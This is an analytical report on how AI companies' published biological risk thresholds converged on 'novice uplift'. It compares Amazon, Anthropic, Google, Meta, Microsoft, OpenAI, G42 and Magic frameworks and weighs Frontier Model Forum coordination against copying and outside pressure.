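# How AI companies converged on a biological risk threshold: the Frontier Model Forum, the Seoul commitments and other channels

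## What a biological risk threshold is and who has coordinated on it

A biological risk threshold is a level of biological capability, defined in advance, at which an AI model's developer commits to testing the model further or guarding it more closely. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in late 2023. They worry that knowledge that speeds up the search for new medicines can also make it easier to build a weapon. By May 2025, six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had each published at least one threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), called them "slight variations" on one idea: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

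The same six companies fund the Forum, a non-profit whose job includes finding common practice. Its report that they agree therefore comes from an interested party, though anyone can check it against the published texts. The six are also rivals, and they could have set the threshold elsewhere, such as at help for trained scientists or at an estimated number of deaths.

### Safety frameworks and the "if-then" rule

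A company sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for, when it adds safeguards, and when it stops. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first of these policies to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published one and METR, a research organisation, published a primer on the idea.

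The Forum describes their structure as "if-then". If tests show that a model has reached a certain ability, the company responds in a way it set out beforehand. It can still release the model, but it must first examine it more closely and strengthen its safeguards. It must then judge whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further, and hold back if it is not. For example, a company might find that its newest model can coach a beginner through work that used to need a specialist. It might then add filters against such requests and tighter security against theft of the model, and test whether both work before deciding about release.

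The argument for this design is that the harms had not yet happened when companies wrote the rules, so building every safeguard immediately might waste effort, but waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late.

### Four ways to set the threshold

The "if" can refer to several things, and the Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares four of them.

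A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. For biological risk, it might require biological tests for every model trained with more than a certain number of operations. Training operations are easy to count, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a dangerous small model can fall below the threshold while harmless large ones take up testers' time. The Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter.

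A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself, expressed as the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, it might refuse to release any model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack killing over 1,000 people by more than a stated amount. The UK's National Risk Register classes events with that death toll as catastrophic. Aviation regulators do roughly this when they limit catastrophic failures per flight hour, but they have good data on how aircraft fail, and AI developers have no comparable record on which to base estimates. Somebody would also have to defend the chosen number in public, which would involve arguing about values as much as evidence.

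Capability thresholds describe something a model can do. One of the Forum's examples is a model that could design a new pathogen with pandemic potential on its own. Developers can test for a capability before release, and capabilities are more directly related to harm than a count of computing operations is. But capability thresholds don't account for context, such as who will use the model and what other barriers they face.

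With an outcome threshold, a company first describes a harmful scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon with a model's help, and then assesses how much the model contributes. Meta took this approach in February 2025. The difficulty is writing scenarios that are both realistic and complete.

Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and is a better guide to risk than compute. Companies facing the same measurement problems might well have made that choice without coordinating, but those problems do not explain why they focused on the threat from beginners. In biology, capabilities and outcomes are also hard to separate. "Helps a beginner make a weapon" describes both an ability of the model and a scenario in the world, so the Forum could count Meta's text as a variation on the others.

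### Novice uplift

The six companies' texts converge on novice uplift, which is help from a model that lets people with little relevant training do what they could not do with other resources. (The Forum calls it "non-expert uplift".) The concept is a comparison, so anyone using it has to specify who counts as a novice, what that person could do without the model, and how large the difference must be. The resources available without the model are the baseline, which might be the web as it stood in a particular year. A model that repeats a textbook adds little if the baseline includes that textbook, but one that works out why a beginner's experiment failed may add a lot, because that kind of help has usually come from experienced people. Researchers can measure the difference directly in an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who have only the baseline.

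Crossing the threshold does not mean that an attack is likely. An attacker would still need a laboratory and materials as well as information, so the Frontier Model Forum treats novice uplift as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Several companies also set thresholds for help to trained scientists or state programmes, but the Forum found less than full agreement on those.

### The Forum and the Seoul summit

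Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to developers of models more capable than the best then in existence. The Forum's *Our mission* now sets a looser test, under which a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members on 4 June 2026, when Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed them in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

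The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists a proven commitment to AI safety as a requirement for admission, alongside technical strength. A company that can demonstrate that commitment is more likely than most to have a safety framework even without joining, so some of the similarity among members probably comes from selection.

The Frontier Model Forum is small for an organisation with such large backers. Its *Annual Report* (2025) gives operating revenue, which comes from members' fees, of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, and has a policy against lobbying. Each member has one seat on the board, usually held by someone in a policy or governance post, such as Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, or Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.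 The Forum also manages what is left of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founders and several philanthropies that has paid for biological tests of AI models.

The Frontier Model Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum wrote that members share lessons and work towards common understandings of how to evaluate and reduce risks. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* page is more specific about biology, listing "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds in the biological domain" among the aims. This is good evidence that the Forum meant to bring thresholds together, but it doesn't show whether the Forum's meetings changed what any company wrote.

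The other main setting was the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, called the Seoul commitments here (Besley, 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*). Benjamin, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*, reported that sixteen companies signed, including all six Forum members, and that they agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so.

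### Timeline

The dates of the Forum's briefs and of its changes in membership come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

- **26 July 2023:** Four companies found the Forum.
- **Late 2023:** Anthropic and OpenAI publish the first safety frameworks.
- **20 May 2024:** Amazon and Meta join the Forum.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **20 December 2024:** The Forum publishes its first brief on biology, a classification of safety tests.
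- **March 2025:** The six members sign an agreement to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in models and worrying capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes.
- **12 May 2025:** The Forum reports an emerging consensus on novice uplift.
- **31 July 2026:** The Forum turns to a newer concern in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the combination of AI agents with specialised biological software.
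- **15 September 2026:** OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- **10 November 2026:** Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports on a Forum scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards.

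### What can converge

"Convergence" can refer to four kinds of agreement among companies. The first is agreement to publish a threshold at all, which is widespread. The Frontier Model Forum counts more than a dozen developers that published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments. The second is agreement that frameworks should cover biology, often as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). This is not guaranteed. The Forum's general finding in June 2025 was only that each member's framework covered at least two of three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

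In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported convergence in wording, meaning that frameworks describe the threshold in similar terms. Convergence in application means that companies use similar tests and reach similar verdicts about comparable models. Companies with identical wording can still reach very different verdicts because, by the Forum's own account, every threshold depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to judge for itself how much help that is.

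For cyber risks, the Forum has started to look at how assessors apply a shared standard. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* commits the Forum to testing whether different assessors who use its jailbreak scale arrive at similar ratings. The equivalent in biology would be to give one model to several companies' assessors and compare their conclusions. Any protection the public gets from a threshold depends on how companies apply it, so agreement on application would matter more than agreement on wording.

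### Rival explanations for similar texts

The companies may have agreed on a threshold. If they did, there should be evidence of meetings before the texts were written and of later revisions that brought the texts closer together. Forum members' texts should also resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders' texts. Ten of the sixteen Seoul signatories did not belong to the Forum, so they can serve as a comparison group, though only a rough one because the Forum selects its members partly for their safety record. If those ten wrote much the same threshold, Forum membership alone cannot explain the similarity. A lack of published minutes would prove little either way, since companies can talk in private.

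Companies can copy each other's frameworks without meeting, because the frameworks are public. The signs of copying are accidental details that a second author had no particular reason to reproduce, such as an odd phrase or the same baseline year. Dates also help identify copying, since a company can only copy a text that already exists. But an employee who changes jobs can also bring a phrase to the new company, and from the outside that would look much the same.

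A shared outside demand, from a government or a public pledge, should produce a different pattern. Companies' texts would cluster around the deadline and be most alike on the points the demand specified. A pledge to publish thresholds can explain why companies published them, but not why they defined those thresholds in terms of novices, unless the pledge mentioned novices or somebody pressed the point in private.

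The companies' staff may also have read the same experts and drawn the same conclusion independently. The Forum's May 2025 brief cites similar discussions by Sandbrink in 2023 and, in 2024, by Bloomfield and colleagues and by the research institute RAND. Sandbrink's paper came out in June 2023, a month before the Forum was founded, so anyone who followed the field could have known of the concern. If companies reached the threshold this way, they should share the concept but differ in phrasing and detail, and firms that had no contact with the others should reach it too. This explanation is hard to separate from coordination because academics and officials took part in the discussions behind the Forum's brief, so a company could have met the same idea in a journal and at a meeting in the same month.

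The companies had already published the six thresholds that the May 2025 brief collected, so the brief cannot have produced them, although earlier conversations at the Forum could have influenced them. The Seoul commitments came too late to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI wrote frameworks in 2023.

A mixture of agreement among competitors and response to outside demand is likely, and the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to plan in 2026 is a recent example. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*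 (李), a Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that the White House told the three companies to settle standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

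## How similar the companies' published thresholds are

The published thresholds describe the same basic scenario, in which a model's help enables someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon. They differ on how much help is enough, what to compare it with, and how far towards an attack the person has to get. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies ran the same tests and got the same results.

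### The wordings side by side

Two collections contain most of the companies' published thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum appended its six members' texts, as of May 2025, to its brief on biosafety thresholds. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes policies from Forum members and from other companies, including G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software. Anthropic has since published version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

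The table shows each company's threshold for people with less training or fewer resources. It includes two versions of a threshold where the wording changed, and two of Microsoft's grades because both are relevant.

| Company and version | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | A "non-subject matter expert" | "Material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools | Not stated | Reliably produces and deploys a weapon |
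| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Online resources of 2023 | Not stated | Creates or obtains a weapon, and deploys it |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | The same | "Significantly help" | Not stated | Non-novel | The same, for weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist" | Not stated | Not stated | Much better able to cause a mass casualty event |
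| Google 3.0, late 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift", with no adjective | A world without generative AI | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, February 2025 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed; "uniquely enable" for the top grade | Other resources available now | Known, medium impact | Succeeds at complex laboratory work |
| Microsoft, high grade, February 2025 | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated | Known | Develops and delivers a weapon |
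| Microsoft, critical grade | A "low-skilled actor" | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated | Known | Develops and delivers a weapon |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Known | Creates a threat |
| G42, February 2025 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "Enabling", with no adjective | Not stated | Not stated | Develops a weapon |
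| Magic, 2024 | A "non-expert malicious actor" | "Expert-level guidance" | Not stated | One that could cause a pandemic | Makes the agent |

Most of the companies describe the person by education or skill, but their descriptions differ. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). G42's is someone with only an introduction to biology. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be almost anybody, including a physics professor. The choice would affect test results, because a graduate may be able to act on advice that leaves a complete beginner stuck. A company that recruits graduates for a trial could therefore find a large effect where a company that recruits beginners finds none. But graduates could also show the smaller effect, if they manage well without the model.

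No company in the table uses a number to define the qualifier in its threshold. G42 and Magic use no qualifier, and Google dropped "significantly" in version 3.0. G42's condition is that the model enables a beginner to develop a weapon. The assessor must still make much the same judgement under this wording, although it sounds stricter. For example, they must decide whether a model that raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% has enabled the beginner to develop a weapon. METR notes that Magic relies more than most developers on numerical benchmarks when it assesses its models. However, Magic's description of biological danger contains no numbers either.

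The thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's requires only that a novice be able to create a biological or chemical threat, while Anthropic's, Amazon's and Microsoft's add deploying or delivering it. A model that gave useful help with production but not delivery could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. Amazon also requires that the person can do it "reliably", and one of Meta's scenarios similarly requires the cell to carry out laboratory procedures consistently. A single lucky success might satisfy OpenAI's wording but would not satisfy Amazon's or that scenario of Meta's.

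The published thresholds are most alike in how they pair people with biological agents. Companies that distinguish between known and new weapons usually match people with little training to known ones and experts to new ones. OpenAI does this, as does Anthropic in its 2026 text. Meta links weapons with new capabilities only to highly skilled groups, and Magic pairs a non-expert making a pandemic agent with an expert making a novel threat. This pairing is more specific than a general worry about beginners, and an outsider shares it. But people might arrive at it separately, because a beginner with an AI adviser is more likely to reproduce something that already exists than to invent something.

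G42 and Magic have novice thresholds although neither belongs to the Forum, but their examples don't establish that this is usual among non-members. METR's table of the threats each policy covers lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code for Cohere, a Canadian developer, but not biological weapons.

### Microsoft, Meta and Google as hard cases

Microsoft's priorities seem to be the reverse of other companies'. It grades models as low, medium, high or critical, and help to low-skilled people appears only at critical. Some assistance to an expert working on a known threat is graded medium. From the labels alone, a reader might conclude that Microsoft starts to worry about beginners at the point where other companies would already have stopped a release.

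Much of the difference comes from how the companies define skill. Microsoft's high grade covers meaningful help to a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education, while OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a novice. The same chemistry graduate could be medium-skilled under Microsoft's definition and a novice under OpenAI's, and both companies would rate meaningful help to that graduate with a known threat as "high". Microsoft's critical grade covers help to people with even less training. There is also a case for Microsoft's low ranking of help to experts. An expert may already be able to make a known weapon, so a little extra help changes less than enabling many people who couldn't make it before.

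Meta's thresholds are harder to compare with the others, though its moderate and high grades also measure uplift. Its scenario concerns small cells, whose members can pool skills and divide the work, so they may need less from a model than one person working alone. Meta connects low and moderate skill with known weapons of medium impact, and it mentions high-impact weapons only in scenarios with highly skilled groups. A model reaches the top grade, critical, only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios, and Meta promises to stop development if it can't mitigate that risk. This condition is different from uplift and more demanding. If a rival's model already on sale could help a cell just as much, Meta's model might give the cell a great deal of help without uniquely enabling anything.

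Google has changed which actors its thresholds describe. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had one level for non-experts developing known biological threats and another for experts developing novel ones. Version 2.0 replaced these groups with a "low-resourced actor", and version 3.0 widened this to "low to medium resourced actors". The newer wording refers to resources rather than training. A rich group may have no scientists, and a skilled biologist may lack money and equipment. Help to that biologist would count on a literal reading of Google's text but would not count as novice uplift. Google may count expertise as a resource, which is presumably how the Forum could include version 2.0 in its consensus.

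Version 3.0 also moves Google's threshold closer to a limit on risk. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. To estimate it, an assessor has to consider what the model can do, how many people would try to cause harm with it, and how often they would succeed. Google limits the estimate to "reference scenarios", but making it still requires more than a capability test.

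The Forum's description of the six texts as "slight variations" is fair for Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and for Microsoft after allowing for its labels. It somewhat overstates how similar Meta's text is to the others. It was reasonable for version 2.0 of Google's text but fits version 3.0 poorly.

### Why the baseline can change the verdict

Two companies that define "significant" uplift the same way can reach different decisions from the same trial if they use different baselines. Suppose novices attempt a difficult task, and 5% succeed with the tools of 2021, 12% with today's tools, and 15% with a new model. A company that compares the model with the 2021 tools finds a 3-fold uplift, or 10 percentage points. A company that compares it with today's tools finds a 1.25-fold uplift, or 3 percentage points. If both define "significant" as at least a doubling, only the first would add safeguards.

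The gap can grow over time when the baseline moves. Suppose three later models raise novices' success rate to 18%, 22% and 27%, and each becomes part of the ordinary tools before the next one arrives. Each improves on its predecessor by less than a quarter, so none of them doubles the success rate. Yet novices with the last model succeed more than five times as often as they did in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as the main argument for a fixed baseline year.

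A fixed baseline year also has a drawback, because it can lead a company to add safeguards to a model that gives an attacker nothing new. Suppose 12% of novices succeed with a new model, the same share as with today's public tools. That is still a 2.4-fold uplift over 2021, so the company would add safeguards. This might be sensible anyway, since somebody has to be the first to guard a dangerous ability. But to measure what one more model adds, the company needs a current baseline, because a fixed one measures how dangerous the available tools have become as a whole. The Forum thinks a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run, but it leaves the choice open.

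The companies have not agreed on a baseline either. OpenAI uses 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and version 3.0 of Google's framework compares models with a world without generative AI. Both baselines would count most of the help that chatbots have brought since 2021. Amazon compares its model with publicly available research and tools, which on a natural reading include rivals' chatbots, so each new product from a rival makes Amazon's threshold harder to cross. Microsoft gives no baseline for its upper grades, though it grades a model as low if the model offers only information that is already public. G42 and Magic name no baseline.

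In the longer form of its threshold, which the Forum reproduced in 2025, Anthropic compared full access to a model with "2023-level online resources". This baseline is ambiguous even though it names a year. An assessor could take it to include the capable chatbots available by then, or only websites and search engines. Anthropic defined the attackers more carefully than the other companies did, assuming they had funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start. The time allowed matters because a beginner might make some progress in a year of study without AI, which would raise the baseline and reduce the measured uplift.

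Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

### The versions in force in late 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy most often, with nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. The threshold for beginners has changed little since version 2.2 and still concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. But Anthropic has narrowed the subject from all CBRN weapons to chemical and biological ones with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and has removed a comparison to 2023. It also now pairs the threshold with a plan to maintain or improve existing protections, so the threshold works more as a reason to keep safeguards than as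 a warning of something to come.

The bigger changes are to the threshold for helping experts. Version 2.1 added a threshold in March 2025 for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, according to Anthropic's (2026) online version history. By version 3.4, the threshold instead describes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates of leading universities. A model crosses it if the model can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit to make a new weapon. The weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Here Anthropic does give a baseline, which is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. It revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely, a change listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

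OpenAI's text, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older, dating from 15 April 2025, and may soon be replaced. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of it went back to December 2023. The reasons for the rewrite concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's critical level for cyberattacks. In November the company was still using its existing biological levels, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests of high and of critical biological capability.

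METR's December 2025 edition has the same biological wording for Meta and Microsoft that the Forum reproduced in May. Google's text had changed by December, from version 2.0 to version 3.0.

These later revisions suggest that the Forum's May 2025 brief did little to bring the companies' texts closer together. If the brief had pulled them together, the next versions should have moved towards the Forum's formula, which mentions limited scientific expertise and a comparison with other available resources. Google added a comparison, but it dropped the adjective and still described its actors by their resources. Anthropic kept its description of beginners and dropped the comparison. Neither company adopted the Forum's sentence. The evidence is thin, because a company that thinks it already agrees with a consensus has no reason to copy a summary of it.

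### When each wording appeared

The first of these policies, Anthropic's from September 2023, described its third safety level in terms of a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over a baseline of sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic expected the added risk to come first from attackers outside governments, but the policy did not mention novices or define the danger by how much training attackers had.

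OpenAI (2023) did so three months later in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023. The framework sorted models into four grades according to whom they could help and with what. It listed people with basic training under high and people with no training under critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with separate levels for non-experts and experts, and Magic published its policy that summer. Anthropic introduced its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds in October 2024. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025.

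The idea spread through the companies' documents over about fourteen months. Three founding members of the Forum published it before any company that joined later, but Magic also published it before Anthropic published its revised threshold.

Microsoft's framework has so much in common with OpenAI's beta that chance is an unlikely explanation. The table paraphrases the two side by side.

| Grade | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
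|---|---|---|
| Low | As useful as existing resources, such as a textbook or search engine | No answer, or information that is already public |
| Medium | Better help for existing experts with known threats | Some help for an existing expert with a known threat |
| High | An expert develops a novel threat, or someone with basic training creates a threat | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for a medium-skilled person with a known one |
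| Critical | An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone creates a known one, or the model completes the whole process with connected equipment | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |

Microsoft's thresholds look like an edited version of OpenAI's. The order of the conditions is better evidence of this than the four grade names, which are common in risk management. At both high and critical, each company puts the expert first and the less-trained person second, joined by "or". Both also write "existing expert", where "expert" would have been enough, and distinguish a novel threat from a "highly dangerous" novel one. Microsoft left out the condition about a model working with connected equipment, changed OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" to "meaningful uplift", and added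 delivery of the weapon. Editing OpenAI's text would also explain Microsoft's strange position on beginners, since OpenAI had already put untrained people in the top grade.

The publication dates show that the wording passed from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft published its framework fourteen months after OpenAI's beta, so OpenAI cannot have taken the beta's scheme from Microsoft's published text. Microsoft cannot have used OpenAI's version 2 either, because it came out two months after Microsoft's framework. By then OpenAI had removed the medium grade for experts with known threats, which METR reports it had given to its o1-preview and o1-mini models.

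G42 may have drawn on OpenAI's beta, but this is much less certain. OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training, and G42 refers to an individual with "only introductory biology experience". This detail stands out because most other companies chose a degree or a general description. G42 also joins a condition about novel weapons to the one about beginners, as OpenAI did, but in the reverse order. However, G42 lacks the beta's four-grade scheme for biology, and a writer could easily have thought of an introductory course without reading OpenAI's example.

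OpenAI may also have borrowed wording from Anthropic. Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and compared models with the resources available in a named year. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its mention of an introductory course, defined a novice as anyone with a "basic relevant technical background", and added a baseline year. The timing is consistent with borrowing, but the phrase is ordinary enough that the companies could have written it independently, and they chose different years. The evidence is far weaker than in Microsoft's case.

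### What copied wording can prove

Microsoft's and OpenAI's thresholds share an unneeded word, the same sequence of conditions and the same distinction between two degrees of novelty. Manuscript scholars use this kind of evidence to work out which texts derive from which. Here, at least one company's writers probably worked from the other's text or from a common source, and the publication dates suggest that the source was Microsoft's text.

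However, publication dates don't show when the documents were written. The Forum's founders had been able to exchange ideas since July 2023, five months before OpenAI published its beta. If OpenAI had circulated a draft among them, Microsoft could have worked from that draft, and the resemblance would be the same as if Microsoft had used the public version. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so its staff had a channel outside the Forum.

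Readers can learn even less from the wording about why a company copied. Microsoft may have thought OpenAI's grades were the best available, or preferred language that another company had already defended in public. It may also have wanted customers to be able to compare the two companies' models. Some companies welcomed borrowing. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it wrote that it had aimed since the first version to offer an example from which others might draw inspiration.

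A lack of shared phrases doesn't prove that companies developed their thresholds independently. Amazon uses its own vocabulary, such as "expert-level, interactive instruction", and Meta's cells and scenarios don't resemble any other company's text. But both companies joined the Forum nine months before they published, so their staff could have heard the idea there and written it up in their own words.

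## How the Frontier Model Forum arrived at a shared biosafety threshold

The Forum reported its consensus on novice uplift in May 2025, after at least eight months of meetings between its members' biosafety specialists and outside scientists. It held the meetings to bring the companies' practices closer together, and all six thresholds it summarised date from after the first known meetings. But OpenAI and Google had published the idea earlier, and Google moved away from the Forum's eventual wording while the group was working. The meetings probably helped refine and spread an idea that some members already held.

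### The working group and its early briefs

On 29 August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that it had set up "an internal standing group of biosafety experts" and begun holding workshops with researchers from universities, industry and government. The group was to develop shared understandings of threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), safety tests and safeguards. The announcement did not mention thresholds for biological risk. The Forum planned to identify the common elements of safety frameworks in a separate workstream.

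Thresholds soon became part of the biology group's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes "bi-monthly" meetings of internal and external experts on threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards, and reports that these meetings informed three briefs. If "bi-monthly" means every two months, the group met about four times between the August announcement and the May 2025 brief. Four meetings would have let members hear how the others planned to define a threshold but left little time to settle the details.

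The Frontier Model Forum published its first brief, on testing, in December 2024. It distinguished benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks, from red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful abilities, and from controlled studies of how much a model helps people. It also sorted tests by subject, from general scientific knowledge to the automation of laboratory work. The Forum wanted to "document and build a preliminary consensus" about such tests, so from the start it was working toward agreement as well as describing what companies already did.

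The December definition of a controlled study includes one of the two parts of the later threshold, the comparison with alternatives such as internet search, but it doesn't specify that the people in the study are novices.

An appendix to the same brief lists 18 public sources on biological testing. Nine are from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, and none is from Amazon or Microsoft. The Forum says the list is incomplete, but it suggests that Amazon and Microsoft had published less and so had more to learn from the group. Both published their first thresholds two months later.

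In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum issued its general brief on types of threshold and hosted an event at the AI summit in Paris titled "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". Four of its members published or revised their frameworks the same month.

### The threshold in the May 2025 brief

The consensus threshold in the May brief is whether a model can significantly enable "individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. The Frontier Model Forum seems to have based this sentence on Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's text, which the Forum reprinted in an appendix, also has "significantly", "individuals or groups", and verbs for obtaining, producing and deploying, in the same order. None of the other five members' texts has those three verbs together. The Forum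 replaced Anthropic's "basic STEM backgrounds" with "limited scientific expertise", and its 2023 baseline with "other available resources", presumably so the sentence would cover the other companies too.

The Forum's sentence joins its verbs with "or", so a model that helps with production alone would cross the Forum's threshold but not Amazon's. Amazon could therefore follow its own framework and add no safeguards to such a model, which means the sentence doesn't set a minimum that all six companies accept.

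The Forum lists five considerations for applying the threshold: uplift itself, its size, the baseline, the attacker's expertise, and whether the help would work in practice. The last includes whether a person could carry out the work reliably and what protections exist outside the AI companies' control. On this view, an unchanged model could become less dangerous if those protections improved.

The brief also names five capabilities that may show that a model has reached the threshold:

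- producing or judging ideas through expert-level scientific reasoning
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design, for example by troubleshooting
- helping with release
- carrying out biological research autonomously

In each case the model has to do significantly better than the baseline resources. Most of these capabilities match stages in the Forum's December brief, so the group was building on its earlier work.

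Two of the capabilities, expert-level reasoning and autonomous research, fit novice uplift poorly. The Forum's examples of expert-level reasoning are forming plausible hypotheses and predicting the results of unpublished experiments, which would be more useful to a researcher than to a beginner. Autonomous research does not involve helping a person, and OpenAI puts a version of it in its critical grade, above its threshold for novices. A model might help beginners a great deal before it could do either.

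The Forum advises companies to use cumulative evidence to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It recommends different methods for different capabilities, such as red-teaming by specialists to assess a model's ideas and uplift studies to assess its practical help to non-experts. This is sensible, since a model can score well on written questions and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. But the Forum sets no pass marks, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

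Suppose a model gives excellent help with design but adds little to what a novice could already find out about acquiring materials. Two companies could both follow the Forum's advice and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. One might decide that it has, because it regards design as the hardest part, while the other might decide that it hasn't, because a novice would still get stuck without materials.

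### What should happen when a model crosses it

Because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or strengthen its safeguards. The Forum's June 2025 technical report separates "enabling capability thresholds", which call for closer attention, from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment. Novice uplift is one of the enabling capabilities. Members use their own tests to decide on release. OpenAI, for instance, considers whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Meta grades the risk of the kind of release it plans. The May brief describes no shared rule for release decisions, although they affect the public more directly.

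Some biosecurity scientists think people rely too heavily on attackers' lack of practical skill as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, help with information matters more than the Forum's caution implies. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Attackers would still need premises and materials, which the Forum also mentions. The Forum later helped fund a laboratory trial that measured novices' performance directly.

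### What the members left open

The Forum did not define "significant" uplift. It warned that companies might be harder to compare because the word is subjective, and suggested that agreeing on a meaning "may be useful". More than a year later, in its July 2026 brief on AI agents, it still wrote of models that can "meaningfully assist" users, without saying how much help that meant.

The members also disagreed about whether to measure uplift against a fixed baseline or a current one. According to the June report, Microsoft's framework uses current tools as the baseline, including models that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum concluded that the question "would benefit from harmonized practices".

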